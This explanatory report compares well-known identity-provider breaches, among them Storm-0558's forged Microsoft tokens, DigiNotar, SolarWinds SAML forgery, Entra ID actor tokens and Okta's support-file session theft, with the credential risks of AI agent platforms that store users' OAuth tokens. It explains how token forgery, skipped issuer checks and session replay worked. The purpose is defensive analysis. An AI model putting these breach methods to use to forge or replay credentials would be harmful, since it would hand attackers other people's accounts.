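# Lessons from Identity Provider Breaches for AI Agent Platforms

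## How identity providers and AI agent platforms hold access for other people

An identity provider is a service that checks who a user is and issues tokens, which are pieces of data that other services accept as proof of identity or permission. Google, Microsoft and Okta run identity providers, and anyone who has pressed a "Sign in with Google" button on another company's website has used one. Many employers send all their staff's logins through a single provider, so an employee signs in once and then opens mail, payroll and shared files without typing another password.

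An AI agent platform is a service that runs AI agents for many users and holds the credentials those agents use in other services. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in other software, such as searching a user's inbox and drafting replies, or finding a bug in a code repository and submitting a fix.

Identity providers and AI agent platforms both hold access that belongs to other people, so a single break-in at either can open many accounts elsewhere. Attackers have stolen signing keys, login sessions and stored permissions from identity providers and from companies that connect one service to another, and public reports on those thefts explain in some detail what failed. Agent platforms are newer and have a shorter record. How many of the lessons from those thefts apply to them depends on what each kind of service keeps.

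### Signing in through an identity provider

Suppose an employee, Ana, opens her company's expense system in a browser. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divide what happens next into six steps:

1. Ana's browser requests a page from the expense system.
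2. The expense system redirects the browser to the company's identity provider.
3. The identity provider looks up what the company requires for this system, perhaps a password and a prompt on Ana's phone, and requests it.
4. Ana supplies it, and the provider issues a token.
5. The browser passes the token to the expense system, which verifies it and applies its own rules about what Ana may do.
6. The expense system lets her in.

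Ana gives her password only to the identity provider. The expense system receives a short, digitally signed text containing statements about her, called claims. Most of today's sign-in buttons use the OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0*, a standard that adds authentication to OAuth, an older standard for permissions. Many corporate systems use a different format, SAML, in which the signed statement is called an assertion.

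The provider keeps a secret signing key and publishes a matching public key. To sign a token, its software combines the signing key with the token's text. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the signature matches the text, but making a valid signature requires the signing key. Changing even one character of the token makes the check fail.

A valid signature shows only that the holder of some key signed the token, so the expense system must also check the token's issuer, audience and expiry time. The issuer is the provider named in the token. The expense system must confirm that this is the provider its owner chose, and must use only the keys that provider reserves for signing such tokens. The audience is the service the token is for. If the payroll system didn't check the audience, the operator of a lunch-ordering site could take the token Ana had presented there and use it to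 enter the payroll system as Ana. After the expiry time, the service should refuse the token even if its signature is valid.

The receiving service can make all four checks itself. Oracle's *Identity Token Validation*, part of the documentation for its cloud identity product, explains that the public keys seldom change, so a service can store a copy and validate tokens locally in the vast majority of cases. This makes sign-in fast and keeps services running when the provider is slow. It also means that the expense system does not ask the provider whether it issued this token or has since withdrawn Ana's access. Galluzzo and Regenscheid call this design stateless. In the stateful alternative, every application looks up the current session on a central server, where an administrator can end it at once. They describe the stateful design as typically more secure, but poorly suited to large decentralised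 systems and to logins that cross from one organisation to another. In *Digital Identity Guidelines*, the US government's guidance on the subject, Temoshok, Richer and colleagues call logins between organisations federation. Most sign-in buttons on the web use it.

Once the checks succeed, the expense system usually starts its own session and leaves a small file, called a cookie, in Ana's browser. The browser sends the cookie with every later request, so she doesn't have to log in again on each page. The cookie is normally a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. A bound token works only with a key, device or session that the rightful holder controls.

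### Connecting a mailbox to an agent

Ana now wants an AI agent to handle her email. If she gave it her password, the agent could do everything she can, and she could stop it only by changing the password. OAuth is the standard for granting access without sharing a password. It produces a delegated credential, which lets a company or agent act for a user in another service.

The company that runs the agent platform first registers with the mail provider, which gives it an identifier and, for software that runs on a server, a secret. When Ana later presses "connect email" on the platform, her browser goes to the mail provider with a request containing the platform's identifier and a list of scopes, the actions that the credential will permit. A mail provider may offer one scope for reading messages, another for sending them, and a third for complete control of the mailbox.

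The mail provider signs Ana in, if she isn't already, and shows her a consent screen with the platform's name and the permissions it requests. This is the only decision she makes in the process, and in a workplace account an administrator may have made it for her by approving or blocking the application for everyone. If she agrees, the mail provider sends her browser back to the platform with a code that works once and expires quickly. The platform's server then sends the code and the platform's own secret directly to the mail provider's server, which returns the tokens. Using a code keeps the tokens out of Ana's browser, where other software might copy them.

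The platform usually receives two tokens. It sends the access token with each request to the mailbox, and that token often expires within about an hour. The refresh token is used only to get new access tokens, and it can last for months or until someone cancels it. The platform keeps both in its own storage under Ana's account. The vendor decides how well to encrypt that storage and which staff and programs can read it, and Ana can't learn either from the consent screen.

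Next Ana types a request to find the landlord's message about the deposit. The language model responds with a structured instruction to search the mailbox. The platform's connector, the link between the platform and the outside service, turns that instruction into a request and sends it to the mail provider with the access token attached. Many connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. The mail provider checks the token and its scopes and returns the matching messages, which the platform passes to the model. In a well-made system the model never handles the token, because ordinary software attaches it after the model has written its instruction.

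By evening the access token has expired, so the platform uses the refresh token to get another, even if Ana is away from her desk or asleep. This lets the agent continue working without her, but it also makes the stored refresh token worth stealing. Permission to read mail generally covers the entire mailbox, including years of old attachments and password-reset messages from other services, even if Ana only ever asks about her landlord.

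OAuth's designers did not have agents in mind. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, updates the threat model of the original specifications to reflect practical experience and OAuth's broader application, and it deprecates some older ways of using the standard.

### Issuing tokens and holding them

The main difference between an identity provider and an agent platform is that an identity provider issues tokens that other systems accept, while an agent platform mostly holds tokens that other systems issued.

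An identity provider's most dangerous secrets are its few signing keys. It can keep them in dedicated hardware that signs tokens on request and never releases the keys. An agent platform with a million users who have each connected a mailbox, a calendar and a file store has three million grants to protect, and such hardware protects them less completely. To use a refresh token, the platform has to send it to the service that issued it, so the token must leave storage in readable form every time.

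Identity providers and agent platforms also differ in how they can cancel stolen access. An identity provider can withdraw a signing key and stop honouring its own refresh tokens. If a thief copies Ana's mail token from an agent platform, the platform can delete its own copy, but the thief's will still work. The mail provider has to cancel the token, at the platform's request or Ana's, so a platform with connectors to hundreds of services depends on hundreds of other companies to do this. Those companies also hold the evidence, since a request made with the stolen token appears in the mail provider's logs, under the name of an application that Ana approved.

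Identity providers and agent platforms overlap, because an agent platform also runs its own login. Anyone who signs in as Ana can instruct her agent and, through it, reach whatever she has connected. Some platforms have also begun to confirm users' identities to other services. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese account of OpenAI's September 2026 developer conference, lists a "Sign in with ChatGPT" feature that lets people use their ChatGPT allowance inside the products of 16 partner companies. To that extent OpenAI is becoming an identity provider, and the lessons about signing keys apply to it directly.

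Agents may need identities as well. In Galluzzo and Regenscheid's six steps, the "end user" may be a person or a piece of software. If an agent acts under Ana's name, its records look like her own work. A separate identity lets the agent have its own permissions and records. 赛博禅心 describes "specialist dots", agents that a company sets up for a job such as accounting or legal work, and reports that they can connect to Microsoft Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents in an organisation. Depending on the arrangement, the platform, the customer or a separate identity provider may have to issue and protect such agents' credentials.

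Some agents can also use passwords. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that dots, OpenAI's continuously running assistants, can now sign in to websites with ChatGPT's Password Manager or with 1Password, a separate product. This lets an agent work on sites that offer no OAuth connection, but without OAuth's main protections. A password has no scopes and seldom expires. If someone steals it, the site has no simple way to distinguish between the agent, the thief and the account's owner.

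### Three kinds of compromise

An attacker who wants to act as Ana without her consent can forge a token, replay a session she has already opened, or use a delegated credential that a company stores for her.

Forging a token requires the signing key or a flaw in the checks. With the key, an attacker can write a token for any user the key covers and choose its audience and expiry time, so short token lifetimes give no protection. Ana's password and phone prompt do not help either, because the forger skips the step in which the provider requests them. In the best-known case, a group Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to enter government mailboxes in 2023. Ryan Galluzzo, the NIST co-author, explains in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* that a compromised key makes attacks much harder to detect and deal with, because the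 tokens it signs look legitimate.

To replay a session, a thief copies and uses the cookie or token that a service gave Ana after the identity provider correctly authenticated her. Because the token is genuine, strong authentication at login doesn't stop the thief unless the token is bound to Ana's device. Until the session ends, the thief can reach whatever Ana could reach in that service, which may include other people's accounts if she is an administrator. If the service is an agent platform, the thief can also use her agent, for example to read her mail without having the mail token.

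In the remaining case, the attacker breaches the company that stores the delegated credentials, as happened at Context.ai, an AI company. No user has to make a mistake at the time of the attack. A refresh token issued to a server application normally works only with that application's own secret, but an intruder who can read the tokens on a platform may well find the secret too. The attacker can do only what the scopes permit, and only to users who made a connection. Within those limits the access is hard to notice, because approved applications normally make requests to the mail provider at all hours.

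Incidents this different can be compared by their blast radius and by what the attacker actually took. The blast radius is the set of users, systems and data that an attacker can reach through one compromise. For a signing key, it includes every user at every service that accepts the key, whether or not the attacker targets them. Galluzzo and Regenscheid therefore recommend limiting what each key can be used for. For an agent platform, the blast radius grows with the number of users whose credentials share one store, the number of services each user has connected, and the breadth of the scopes. It can also include accounts that nobody connected to the agent, because a mailbox may contain their passwords and reset links. Companies do not always distinguish in their announcements between what an attacker could reach and what the attacker took.

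Detection delay is the time from the first unauthorised access to the moment someone recognises it. If an intruder enters on 1 March and an analyst recognises the intrusion on 20 March, the delay is 19 days, even if the company shuts the intruder out only on the 22nd and informs customers in April. The true delay may be longer than the published figure, because investigators date the first access from whatever logs survive. According to Galluzzo and Regenscheid, many real cases of token theft and forgery could be detected only by monitoring account activity and reviewing the cloud provider's logs. The four checks on a token would not have raised an alarm, because the tokens passed them.

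### How many people use such agents

Agents with access to other accounts are a recent consumer product, and their use is growing quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (July 2025) presented an agent that combined web browsing with research and could use connectors to services such as Gmail and GitHub. Its successors, dots, run around the clock on a cloud computer of their own and can connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch post. At launch in September 2026, OpenAI limited dots to its more expensive plans. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* reports that by 2 December they were available worldwide on the Plus, Pro and Business plans and switched on by default for Enterprise customers.

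Meta announced its own personal agent, Muse, on 8 September in *Introducing Muse* (2026). Muse can enter other apps to send emails and make payments, according to Reuters' *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (2026). Six weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts, according to Veiga's Associated Press report *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026).

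OpenAI's published totals are larger and less specific. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom may never have connected anything. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese press report on the same event, gives a narrower figure of more than 35 million weekly users of ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's agents for office work and programming. It also reports that 2.5 million businesses use OpenAI's products. Many of those agent users will have linked a code repository or a company file store, but the figure also includes those who have not.

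Estimating the blast radius requires the number of connected accounts, which none of these figures measures. Zuckerberg's 10 million are Muse accounts, and a person can open one without linking a mailbox. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported from internal Meta data, a few weeks after the launch, that over 3 million people prompted Muse at least once a week and over 4 million used it in some way. Weekly use probably understates the number of stored credentials. Someone who connects a mailbox in September and stops using Muse by October drops out of the weekly count, but the refresh token may keep working until that person, the platform or the mail provider cancels it.

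## Forged tokens: stolen signing keys and faulty checks

In May and June 2023 the hacking group Storm-0558 used forged login tokens, signed with a stolen Microsoft key, to read the email of US officials who dealt with China. The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US panel of government officials and private security experts, gathered evidence from 20 organisations, including Microsoft, its main competitors and several victims. The report describes the group as affiliated with the Chinese government and engaged in espionage.

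### The mailboxes that Storm-0558 read

The group entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Gina Raimondo, then the US Commerce Secretary; Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China; and Congressman Don Bacon. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. At least 391 of the personal accounts were in the United States, and some were Hotmail accounts of current and former staff of a government body the group had also breached. Victims outside the United States included four government entities and four educational ones.

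After the State Department alerted Microsoft, the company's analysts first assumed that malware on officials' devices was stealing genuine tokens. They needed ten days to establish that Microsoft's identity system had never issued the tokens. Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) put the number of affected organisations at about 25, slightly above the Board's later figure.

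These counts are probably more reliable than most breach totals. Microsoft's systems had stopped signing tokens with the stolen key, so once the analysts knew which key the group held, they could search the mail logs for it and treat every match as a forgery. But the counts cover only Microsoft's mail services, and the key could also give access to other systems.

### Why the key still worked in 2023

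Microsoft runs separate sign-in systems for personal accounts, such as Outlook.com and Xbox, and for the work accounts of companies and governments. The work system, now called Entra ID, was then Azure Active Directory. Each system has its own signing keys. The stolen key was a consumer key, made in 2016 to sign tokens for personal accounts.

Identity providers periodically replace their signing keys, which limits how long a stolen key is useful. To rotate a key, the provider creates a new one, adds the matching public key to its published list and starts signing with the new key. Once the last tokens signed with the old key have expired, the provider removes the old public key from the list. From then on, a service that checks tokens against the current list rejects anything signed with the old key, including forgeries.

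Microsoft left the 2016 key on the list after its certificate expired. The cloud security company Wiz compared archived copies of the list for *Compromised Microsoft Key* and found that the certificate was valid from 5 April 2016 to 4 April 2021, but that the key stayed on the list until some time between 27 June and 5 July 2023. The certificate's expiry made no difference to services that checked only whether the key was on the list.

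The Cyber Safety Review Board traces this to a series of postponements. Microsoft had designed its consumer sign-in system more than 20 years earlier, without any automatic way to replace keys. It later automated rotation in the work system and planned to do the same for the consumer system, but had not done so by 2023. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. In 2021 one of these manual rotations contributed to a major cloud outage, and Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys entirely. It had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but delayed this because it had difficulty strengthening the consumer key systems. Microsoft also had no automatic alert to tell the responsible teams how old their active keys were, so nothing prompted them to resume the work.

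The pause in key rotation is understandable. Services keep copies of a provider's public keys, and if the provider switches to a new key before those copies are up to date, people with valid accounts can't sign in. Users notice that outage within minutes, but an old key causes no visible trouble until a thief uses it. The Board still cited the decision to stop rotation and the failure to prioritize the automated replacement as evidence that Microsoft gave security risks too little weight for a company with over a billion customers.

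### How a consumer key opened work mailboxes

Tokens signed with the old key should have given access only to personal mailboxes. They also gave access to work mailboxes because Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service for organisations, did not check which kind of account the key was valid for. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) describes how this happened.

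Many customers wanted to build applications that accepted both personal and work accounts. In September 2018 Microsoft made this easier by publishing the public keys of both account systems at a single address. Until then, a service that used the work system's list could assume that every key on it was a work key. With the shared list, the service also had to check that the issuer named in the token matched the key's issuer. Microsoft explained this in its documentation but did not add the check to the library it gave developers for verifying signatures.

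Microsoft's mail developers moved Exchange to the shared list of signing keys in 2022. They assumed the library performed the complete check, so they did not write the issuer comparison themselves. As a result, Exchange accepted a token that named a State Department employee but was signed with a key meant for Hotmail users.

A further flaw let the group renew its access without forging a new token each time. With a forged token, the group could get into Outlook Web Access, the browser version of Microsoft's mail service, and obtain ordinary Exchange access tokens from an internal service there. According to Microsoft, that service would also issue a new token to anyone who presented one of its earlier ones.

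### What each fault contributed

Storm-0558 needed both a consumer key that still worked and a mail system that didn't check what the key was for to read government mail. The two faults arose in different parts of Microsoft. The company had meant to retire the key in March 2021, and its mail system, Exchange, became vulnerable in 2022, when it started using the shared key list. If Microsoft had retired the key on schedule, the key would have been useless before Exchange had the flaw.

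If Microsoft had fixed only the mail system, Storm-0558 could still have forged tokens for personal accounts, including the Hotmail accounts of government staff. The Cyber Safety Review Board concludes that the intrusion would have been far narrower and would not have affected the State Department or any other enterprise customer.

If Microsoft had fixed only its key rotation, the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 and would have opened neither work nor personal mail. According to the Board, Microsoft could have fixed the rotation by continuing to replace keys by hand, finishing the move to automatic rotation, or setting up an alert for ageing keys. Exchange would still have had its flaw, though, and a thief with a current consumer key could have used it.

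Rotating the key would have prevented more of the damage in this case, assuming the group copied the key once and couldn't return for the next one. A thief with lasting access to the place where the keys are kept can take the replacement too. Microsoft doesn't know when the theft happened, but the group's later behaviour suggests it copied the key only once. When Microsoft cancelled the key, the group tried to make new tokens, failed, and went back to phishing for the same mailboxes.

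### How far the key could have reached

The Board found that the key and the flaw together gave access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. Storm-0558 used only a tiny part of that access. Microsoft believes that the group held back because it weighed the value of each mailbox against the chance of discovery. The attacker's caution therefore limited the number of victims more than any barrier in Microsoft's systems did.

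Other applications also trusted the key. Wiz used Microsoft's public documentation and key lists to work out which ones. An application's exposure depended on the kinds of account it accepted, and applications that used an older version of Microsoft's sign-in protocol were not exposed.

| Accounts the application accepted | What a forger with the key could do |
|---|---|
| Personal accounts only | Enter as any personal user |
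| Personal and work accounts | Enter as any personal user, and also as a work user if the developer had left out the issuer check |
| Work accounts from any organisation | Enter only if the developer had chosen the shared key list |
| Work accounts from a single organisation | Nothing |

The top two rows include Microsoft products such as OneDrive and Teams, and other companies' websites with a "Login with Microsoft" button. Those companies had to write their own issuer check until Microsoft added one to its official developer software on 12 July 2023. Wiz analyzed what was possible, and neither Wiz nor Microsoft reported forged logins outside mail. Microsoft was confident that there were none, but Wiz points out that most application owners don't record which key signed a token, so few could have checked their own logs for a forgery.

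### How the key got out

Nobody has established how Storm-0558 obtained the key. Microsoft's investigators drew up 46 hypotheses, including a malicious insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, they had confirmed none of these when the Board finished its review in March 2024.

An earlier break-in is the main suspected source of the stolen key. In 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, which made mobile network software. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's computer. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, and the group captured a login token and replayed it to enter Microsoft's corporate network. The group was in the network at some point between April and August 2021 and looked for documents about identity systems.

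In a March 2024 update to its explanation of the incident, Microsoft said its leading hypothesis was that operational errors let the key leave the isolated token-signing system, and that the group found it in a debugging environment that the engineer's account could access. Microsoft has no log of the theft and has not found a file containing the key, and it had to correct an earlier, more confident version of this explanation. *Securing our future* (2025), Microsoft's progress report on its security programme, still refers only to the methods it suspects the group used.

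A company that doesn't know how attackers stole a key can't be sure it has fixed the weakness they used. The Board also considered it unresolved whether the group had taken other keys or sensitive data.

Microsoft has since changed how it stores signing keys and how it checks tokens, the two things that failed. By April 2025 it had moved the signing keys of both systems into protected storage, partly in dedicated hardware, with automatic rotation. By then, a single software library was validating 90% of Entra ID tokens for Microsoft's own applications. Microsoft reported in November 2025 that about 95% of the machines that sign Entra ID tokens ran on confidential computing, which keeps a program's memory encrypted while it runs. That would help against the suspected route of theft, because a copy of the signing program's memory should no longer reveal the key.

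### DigiNotar and the limits of trust in a signer

The missing check in Exchange has a precedent on the web. A certificate authority vouches for websites much as an identity provider vouches for people. It signs certificates that each tie a web address to a public key, and a browser treats a site as genuine if an authority it trusts has signed the site's certificate.

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its systems to issue 531 fraudulent certificates, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security*. One covered Google's addresses. Someone with such a certificate who also controls part of the network can pose as Google and read what people send to it. This happened to internet users in Iran and may have affected up to 300,000 of them. DigiNotar hired the security firm Fox-IT to investigate, and Fox-IT's chief executive published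 the first findings in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011).

Browsers verified DigiNotar's signature correctly, but most did not check whether Google had chosen DigiNotar to vouch for its sites, because the web's rules allowed every trusted authority to sign for every address. One careless authority could therefore endanger the users of any website, including sites that had no dealings with it. Google's Chrome did make this check for Google's own sites, using a built-in list of the authorities that could vouch for them.

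DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments, but CIO's *One year after DigiNotar breach, Fox-IT details extent of compromise* quotes Fox-IT's finding that the firewall contained many exceptions for traffic between them. Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers* reports that the intruder gained full control of all eight servers that issued certificates. An intruder with that control can have the servers sign anything without copying the signing key, so storing the key in hardware that never releases it doesn't prevent forgery.

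The forgeries were also harder to count than in Microsoft's case. DigiNotar's servers were signing genuine certificates for customers in the same period, so a valid DigiNotar signature did not by itself show that a certificate was forged. DigiNotar went bankrupt after the breach, and Fox-IT could not rule out that the intruder had forged certificates that nobody ever identified.

### Forged SAML assertions in the SolarWinds campaign

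Microsoft's consumer key covered all its personal accounts, whereas the forgers in the 2020 SolarWinds campaign used keys that each belonged to one organisation. The US government attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers tampered with the build process at SolarWinds, a software company, so that its updates carried malware to customers. Uren (2024), in *CSRB Lashes Microsoft’s ‘Cascade of Security Failures’ + Supply Chain Compromises*, places this method in a long line of attacks through suppliers.

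That gave the attackers a way into the customers' networks. At some customers, they took control of the organisation's own identity server and stole the key it used to sign SAML assertions. With the key, they could write an assertion for any employee and present it to the organisation's cloud services, including its email. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, described the technique in an alert in December 2020, and investigators confirmed its use in victims' networks.

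The cloud services did not make the kind of mistake Exchange made in 2023. Each customer had told them to trust assertions signed with its key, and the forged assertions were signed with that key. The services could not tell whether the identity server had issued an assertion. A real login leaves a record on both the identity server and the cloud service, but a forged one leaves a record only at the cloud service. An organisation could find forged logins by comparing the two sets of logs, but the cloud service had only its own.

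When a signing key belongs to a single organisation, the damage from its theft stays within that organisation. The attackers therefore had to break into each organisation's identity server separately. They could do so at many organisations only because SolarWinds' update had already given them access to those networks.

### Actor tokens in Entra ID

In July 2025, less than three months after Microsoft's progress report, security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw that could have let him take control of nearly every organisation that used Entra ID, without a stolen key. *One Token to rule them all* (2025) describes the flaw, CVE-2025-55241.

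Entra ID keeps each customer organisation in a separate compartment called a tenant. Microsoft's services sometimes need to act for a user when they communicate with each other, for instance when Exchange looks something up in an organisation's directory. They did this with an undocumented credential called an actor token. Entra ID signed the actor token, which identified the service. The service then placed it inside an outer token that named the user. The outer token was unsigned, so the receiving system had to accept whatever the service had written there.

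Azure AD Graph, an old interface for reading and changing an organisation's directory, accepted such tokens without checking that the actor token came from the same tenant as the user being impersonated. An attacker could therefore use a token from one tenant to impersonate an administrator in another. Mollema confirmed this with test tenants he had access to. He believes the flaw affected every tenant in the world except, probably, those in the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments.

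Actor tokens also lacked most of the usual safeguards. Each token stayed valid for 24 hours, and nobody could revoke it in that time. It bypassed the access rules that administrators set for their own organisations. Microsoft did not log when it issued these tokens, and the old interface kept no record of who read data through it. Changes to a directory usually left an entry in the audit log, but under the name of the impersonated administrator. Mollema argues that the whole design should never have existed.

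Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft had corrected it worldwide by 17 July. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records. This offers customers some reassurance, but they can't fully check it themselves, because an attacker who only read a customer's directory would have left no trace in that customer's logs. Mollema published a search that finds traces of changes made with actor tokens, so organisations can check for this more damaging kind of misuse.

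Exchange in 2023 and Azure AD Graph in 2025 failed in much the same way. Both accepted tokens from outside the population they served because they did not check whether a signature made with a real Microsoft key was valid for the particular customer.

### An AI provider's own keys

None of these four cases involved an AI provider, so their lessons for one are inferred from how agent platforms work. A thief can't use a platform's keys to forge the tokens other companies have issued to it, but the platform also signs or issues its own credentials. Three kinds could fail as Microsoft's did: tokens that keep users logged in, tokens that identify agents, and tokens that internal programs present to each other.

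On an agent platform, the keys that sign login sessions are the closest equivalent to Microsoft's 2016 key. If the platform's services check little more than a session token's signature, a thief with the signing key could pose as Ana, the user from the earlier example, and read her mail through her agent. Strong encryption of the stored tokens would not help, because the platform would decrypt them for what looked like an ordinary request. Ana's mail provider would see the usual application connecting from the usual servers.

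Providers that sell to both consumers and companies also face the problem that Exchange had. OpenAI, for example, offers its dots on personal plans and to Enterprise customers. If such a provider keeps separate keys for the two groups, every shared service, such as file storage or connectors, has to check which group's tokens a key may sign. A developer who assumes that a library does this could repeat the mistake of Microsoft's mail developers. The risk increases when other companies accept the provider's logins, as the partners in "Sign in with ChatGPT" do, because those companies write some of the checks themselves. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* that the US guidance on token forgery became final in September 2026. The draft recommended limits on what each key can do.

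Companies can already give their AI agents identities in Entra ID, according to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026). These agents depend on Microsoft's keys and checks, just as the companies' staff do. An AI provider that issues agent identities itself must protect the keys and run the checks itself. Its tokens will often have to name both an agent and the person it acts for, as actor tokens did. If the signature covers only the agent's name, any agent can claim to act for anyone. Even if it covers both names, the receiving service still has to confirm that the agent and the user belong to the same customer, and that the user has authorised the agent.

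Outsiders know least about a platform's internal service tokens. When Ana's agent searches her mail, one of the platform's programs asks another to use her stored credential, and the second program must decide whether to accept the request. If it accepts any internal token that names the user, someone who can make such tokens can use each user's stored credentials in turn. Customers would probably have no logs of this, just as Microsoft's customers had no logs of actor tokens being issued.

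The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports an attack that began with a leaked master key for LiteLLM, a program that developers use to send requests to many companies' AI models. Nobody had revoked the key, and the attackers used it to steal tokens for GitHub, where developers store code. They then published a malicious software package that stole credentials and installed a backdoor. The attackers did not forge any tokens, because a master key grants access directly and does not sign tokens. But as in the Storm-0558 case, a powerful credential still worked after it should have been revoked.

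Internal tokens should still be the easiest of these to protect, because the provider runs both the program that issues them and the one that checks them. It can look up each token in a record of those it has issued, which the Cyber Safety Review Board notes is not possible when outside services do the checking. It can also replace the keys often without the risk, which an identity provider faces, of locking people out of another company's software.

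## Stolen sessions and weak internal systems around the provider

Attackers can also get into an identity provider's customer accounts while its signing keys stay secret and its token checks work. This happened to Okta, which handles staff logins for thousands of companies, in autumn 2023. The intruder entered Okta's customer support system and found working login sessions in files that customers had uploaded. Okta's first advisory, *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (Bradbury, 2023), stressed that this system was separate from the production service, through which customers' employees sign in.

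### The support files at Okta

The intruder used the username and password of a service account, an account meant for software rather than a person, which could view and update customers' support cases. Okta's fuller report, *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023), explains how the password probably leaked. An Okta employee had signed in to Chrome on a work laptop with a personal Google profile, and the service account's username and password were saved in that personal Google account. Okta managed neither the Google account nor the employee's personal devices. Its chief security officer, David Bradbury, thinks someone most likely compromised one of these, but Okta did not establish which.

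Okta's own product is largely designed to stop people from logging in with only a stolen password. A service account is hard to protect this way because no person is there to approve a phone prompt. Bradbury doesn't mention a second check on this service account.

The support files were valuable because they could contain customers' session cookies. When a customer reported a problem, Okta's engineers often asked for an HTTP Archive (HAR) file, a recording of the traffic between a browser and a website, so that they could replay what the customer had seen. Anyone who opens a file containing a session cookie may be able to use the cookie until the session ends. The people who report faults to an identity provider are often administrators, whose sessions may allow changes to accounts across a whole company.

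Between 28 September and 17 October 2023 the intruder opened files belonging to 134 customers, less than 1% of Okta's total. Some were HAR files containing session tokens, and the intruder used these to take over the Okta sessions of five customers. The Record names three of them: the password manager 1Password, the access-management firm BeyondTrust and the internet security company Cloudflare.

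The intruder opened files belonging to 134 customers. Bradbury does not say how many customers' cases the service account could have opened, which would be the blast radius inside the support system. Okta missed the file downloads at first because its investigators looked at a different type of log entry. The title of Security Affairs' *Okta reveals additional attackers’ activities in October 2023 Breach* indicates that Okta later reported further activity by the attackers.

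At least three of the five customers whose sessions were hijacked sell security products. The intruder may have chosen them for the access they could provide to others, or only because their sessions still worked. Cloudflare suffered a second intrusion that November because it had not replaced credentials exposed in the Okta breach.

Okta disabled the service account, added monitoring to the support system and blocked personal Google profiles in Chrome on its laptops. It also gave customers a feature they could switch on to bind administrators' sessions to a network location, so that an administrator whose network changes has to log in again. This would probably have hindered the intruder, since most of the IP addresses Okta published for the attack belonged to commercial VPN services.

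None of those four measures kept live tokens out of the support files. Okta recommended that customers remove cookies and tokens from a HAR file before sharing it. That makes the safety of the support system depend on administrators remembering to clean a long technical file while they are trying to fix a login fault. Okta could have removed the tokens itself when the file arrived.

### The contractor's computer in 2022

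Okta had already been breached through its support staff in January 2022, when the extortion group Lapsus$ took control of a computer used by a support engineer at Sitel, a contractor that answered customers' questions for Okta. Okta at first warned that the breach might affect up to 366 customers, the number whose accounts Sitel's staff had accessed over five days. Its final investigation found that the group had controlled the computer for 25 minutes and viewed two customers' accounts. The group did not manage to change any settings or reset any passwords.

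The two figures differ so much because a support engineer can reach far more accounts than an intruder has time to open. Okta says its technical support engineers look up users, applications and groups in a customer's organisation and read the event log. With the consent of one of the customer's administrators, they can also perform limited administrative tasks, such as sending an employee a password-reset link or a temporary password. An honest engineer will follow the consent rule, but it restrains an intruder at the engineer's computer only if the software blocks these tasks until the customer approves them.

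AI providers use contractors too. In April 2026 Anthropic investigated a report that unauthorised users had accessed Mythos, a model it had released to a small group of companies to help them find software vulnerabilities. CBS News reported that the access came through an outside vendor's environment, and that Anthropic had so far found no breach of its own systems.

### Sessions copied from users' own computers

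Thieves can steal sessions from users' computers as well as from a provider's support files. Infostealers are malicious programs that collect saved passwords, session tokens and other secrets from infected machines. Criminals sell the results in bundles called stealer logs. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) reports what Okta's researchers found in a 7 GB collection that appeared on a Telegram channel on 2 August 2026.

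| Found in the collection | Number |
|---|---|
| Infected machines, in 162 countries | 5,871 |
| Different JSON web tokens, a common format for signed tokens | 44,791 |
| JSON web tokens that were probably for AI services | 555 |
| Encrypted tokens used for authentication | 2,937 |
| Tokens, signed or encrypted, that had not expired on 2 August | 1,843 |
| Working API keys for AI-related services | 24 |

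The 555 tokens are only about 1.2% of the JSON web tokens, but they understate the number from AI accounts. Most of the 2,937 encrypted tokens came from OpenAI, which adds well over a thousand. A thief can't read an encrypted token but can still present it to OpenAI, whose servers can decrypt it. The collection also included tokens from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Character.ai and the programming tool Cursor.

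About 4% of all the tokens had not expired when the collection appeared. The Hacker News doesn't break these down by service, so the number of AI accounts a thief could have entered that day is unknown. Some of the unexpired tokens may not have worked, because services may already have cancelled those sessions. Anyone who held the logs before they reached Telegram would have had more live sessions.

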